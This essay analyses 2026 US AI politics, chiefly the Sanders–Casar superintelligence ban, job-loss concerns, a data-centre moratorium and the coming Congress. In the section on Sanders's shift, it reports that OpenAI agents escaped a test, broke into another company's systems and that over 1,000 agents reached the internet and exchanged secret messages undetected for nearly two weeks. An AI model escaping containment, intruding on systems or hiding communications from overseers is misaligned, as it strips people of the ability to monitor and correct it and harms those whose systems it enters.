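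The pause would apply to the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before public release. The sponsors' summary gives no deadline for setting up the department, so a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed. That would give AI companies a reason to lobby for a working regulator. But the same president could decline to prosecute violations, which would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

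The summary never mentions jobs, but the ban could protect more of them than any other measure in the table. Under its charter, OpenAI aims to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the ban would make building them illegal. It would not protect the Ohio clerk's job, because software that reads insurance claims is far from matching people across a broad range of tasks.

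### From jobs to loss of control

Sanders was warning about both job loss and loss of control over AI before the incidents of summer 2026. His Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, raised economic upheaval and the fear that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet. But in a Senate speech of 25 February, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), he listed "massive job displacement" first among AI's effects and spent more than twice as long on job loss as on loss of control. The remedy he announced was a ban on new data centres.

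In another speech on 22 June, also in the Congressional Record (2026), he promoted two bills, the data-centre moratorium and the public wealth fund. He again began with the economy, then moved on to children, privacy, elections and war, and only then warned that AI might escape human control. He complained that Congress had passed no significant law on the effects of AI and blamed the industry's campaign spending.

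Then, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August to demand that they pause development. His letter covers escaped models and the first viruses created with AI, but doesn't mention jobs. The 3 September announcement of the ban, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention jobs either. It bases the case for the bill on the summer's events. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

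This order of events suggests that the incidents were the immediate cause. If fear of job loss had been enough to make Sanders propose a ban on superintelligence, he would probably have done so between February and June, when he talked about jobs most. Instead he proposed stopping construction and sharing the profits. Dario Amodei's call for slower development came nine days after Sanders announced the ban, so it can't explain his proposal. Sanders may also have seen a political opening. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) presents the bill as a sign that he believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy.

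Fear of job loss may still have prepared Sanders to respond to the incidents. It led his committee staff to write a report on AI in 2025, and by July 2026 he had met AI researchers, given speeches on the technology and introduced two bills. A senator who had ignored AI until then would have needed longer to respond. This is an inference from the timing and can't be tested, but it fits the record better than explaining the bill by the job warnings alone or the incidents alone.

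At the launch on 23 September, Sanders compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. The AI company employees who endorsed the bill also talked about catastrophe. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of current development. Only eight days earlier, Sanders had warned the Pro-Human Assembly about lost jobs as well as loss of control, so he and Casar seem to have deliberately based their case for this bill on safety.

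### Why the Alliance for Secure AI held back

The Alliance for Secure AI campaigns on the same dangers but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but added that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He had responded similarly to the Great American AI Act, praising its focus on catastrophic risk without supporting its override of state laws.

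His statement doesn't explain his objection to the bill, but China is one likely reason. On 2 September he had called for Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement on AI. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but it would stop American developers whether or not they had been reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause for that reason.

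Another possible reason is that Steinhauser is a Republican strategist, and no Republican had joined the bill. An organisation that wants to persuade conservatives would take a risk by endorsing the work of two leading progressives. Neither explanation involves jobs, and the sponsors' summary contains no job provisions, so this case is poor evidence that demands about work drive safety groups away.

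Some legislators looked for a milder response that both parties could support. Common Dreams reports that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act based on voluntary guidelines. Unlike the ban, it had Republican support, but developers would be free to ignore the guidelines.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

People who work on bias or job loss have often complained that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they used news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then measured how worried participants were about each kind of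 harm.

The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. So safety campaigners probably don't reduce public sympathy for workers, at least shortly after people read a headline.

The question here is the reverse, whether fear of job loss draws concern away from catastrophe, and the main finding doesn't settle it. Researchers could test this directly by showing one randomly assigned group a story about AI layoffs and another an unrelated story, then asking both whether they support mandatory safety tests. If support were 70% in the first group and 75% in the second, the layoff story would have reduced support for safety tests. If support were 80% in the first group instead, the story would have increased it.

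Research on other subjects suggests that new worries crowd out old ones less than people expect. Psychologists have long proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat displaces an old one. But when Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in 2019 and again in June 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the residents' concern about climate change had not fallen. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers and keeping AI under human control had similar support, though respondents didn't have to choose between them.

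Committees have limited time and a senator can push only a few bills at once, so job-loss politics could draw effort away from frontier-risk bills. Sanders is the clearest possible example, since his AI bills before September dealt mainly with data centres and wealth. Local politics has also focused on data centres, on a larger scale. By his count in June, more than 50 cities, towns and other communities had paused new data centres, and opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in three months. But much of this opposition was about electricity bills, so not all of it can be attributed to fear of job loss.

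California's record suggests that job-loss politics has not diverted lawmakers from frontier-risk bills. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier-safety law, and two weeks later vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. Cappelletti reports that in 2026 Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. The order is dated 18 September, and Newsom signed the layoff-disclosure law, SB 951, on 30 September. A legislature with a large Democratic majority can evidently handle safety and jobs in the same year. Congress passes far fewer laws, so bills there may compete more for time. But the Hawley and Warner bill has not become law, so it has not visibly taken a safety bill's place.

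### Safety tied to everything else

The data-centre moratorium is the best example of an overloaded bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed one or more laws meeting a list of conditions. Those laws would have to require the government to review and approve AI products before release, and include policies to prevent job displacement, share AI companies' wealth, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, avoid harm to the climate, let communities reject data centres, end subsidies and guarantee union jobs. Even then, construction could resume only if Congress expressly ended the moratorium.

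Even the strictest safety-testing law in the world would therefore leave the moratorium in place unless Congress also met the other demands. Suppose Congress had a 50% chance of passing an adequate law on each of three issues: safety, jobs and wealth, and data centres. If those chances were independent, it would have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three laws. In practice the chances would be linked, because the same party would support most of these laws, but passing all three would still be less likely than passing any one of them.

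Because the bill combines its demands, a senator who wants safety reviews but sees no need for union labour agreements has to vote for both or neither. Supporters could answer that combining them forces any company that wants to build to accept them all, but that is true only once the moratorium is law. The bill's findings also emphasise job loss. Of the ten warnings they attribute to experts and business leaders or draw from their plans, six are about machines replacing workers, while Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity is listed ninth.

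The moratorium had little chance in a Republican Senate anyway, so its failure to advance doesn't prove that these demands sank it. The Great American AI Act doesn't prove that such demands sink bills either. Workforce data was one of the draft's four pillars, alongside frontier safety, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). But the main objections were to preemption and audits, and few people seem to have objected to the job forecasts. Some safety groups came to support the bill in July, when the sponsors dropped the workforce provisions, but the narrower override of state laws is the more likely reason.

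### Whose cause safety becomes

The superintelligence ban could make frontier safety more of a Democratic cause, though it is not purely one now. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu 2026, Semafor) reports that progressives want potential Democratic presidential candidates to make the ban a top priority. If those candidates adopt it, Republican voters will hear about superintelligence mainly from Democrats, and some may reject audits and incident reports along with the ban. Conservatives who see safety warnings and redistribution as a single influence operation already have a reason to reject them.

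Voters had not divided that way in the AP-NORC poll, which began the day after the ban's launch. A few days may be too short for a new bill to change anyone's mind, so the poll is better evidence of the effect of the preceding year of argument over jobs and data centres. Republicans in Congress also continued to sponsor the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

President Trump's position is less clear. At the United Nations in September he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, making a national goal of what Sanders and Casar wanted to prohibit. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His tone had softened since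 he called AI risk a "hoax", but in these remarks he neither committed to signing a safety law nor gave fear for jobs as a reason for the change. The summer's incidents or the election would explain the change at least as well.

### Votes in the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, when any federal bill in the table that has not passed will expire. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Investors seem to have expected some change too, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. The loss doesn't show which change they feared, because taxes, data-centre limits and safety rules would all reduce the companies' profits.

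Control of the committees may matter more at first than control of the floor. The Commerce Committee received both the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and the data-centre moratorium, and Cruz will no longer lead it. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. She opposed his moratorium on state AI laws, and as chair she could give a testing bill its first hearing without Republican support.

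Passing a law is much harder. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election and gained at least seven. With 54, they would need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need, and 13 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto. Overriding a veto would also take roughly 50 Republicans in the House. The superintelligence ban started with no Republican supporters in either chamber. *Reason* reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would affect fewer of today's products but would still restrict research that leading developers consider important.

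Trahan's revised plan starts from a better position because it grew out of a bill with three Republican sponsors. But a federal floor would not provide the single standard that many Republicans and AI companies wanted. To replace the votes she might lose, she could add a jobs provision, such as the layoff reports that Hawley and Warner want. These would cost a frontier developer almost nothing and could interest unions that had no place in the FRONTIER Act. Hawley has already sponsored both a safety bill and a job bill, so he probably would not object to combining the two.

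Such a bargain would be the first good evidence that fear of job loss can win votes for frontier-safety bills. It would work best if the job provisions stayed small. A reporting duty gives a worried legislator something to show voters, while a robot tax or a halt to construction would probably lose more Republican votes than it gained from anyone else.
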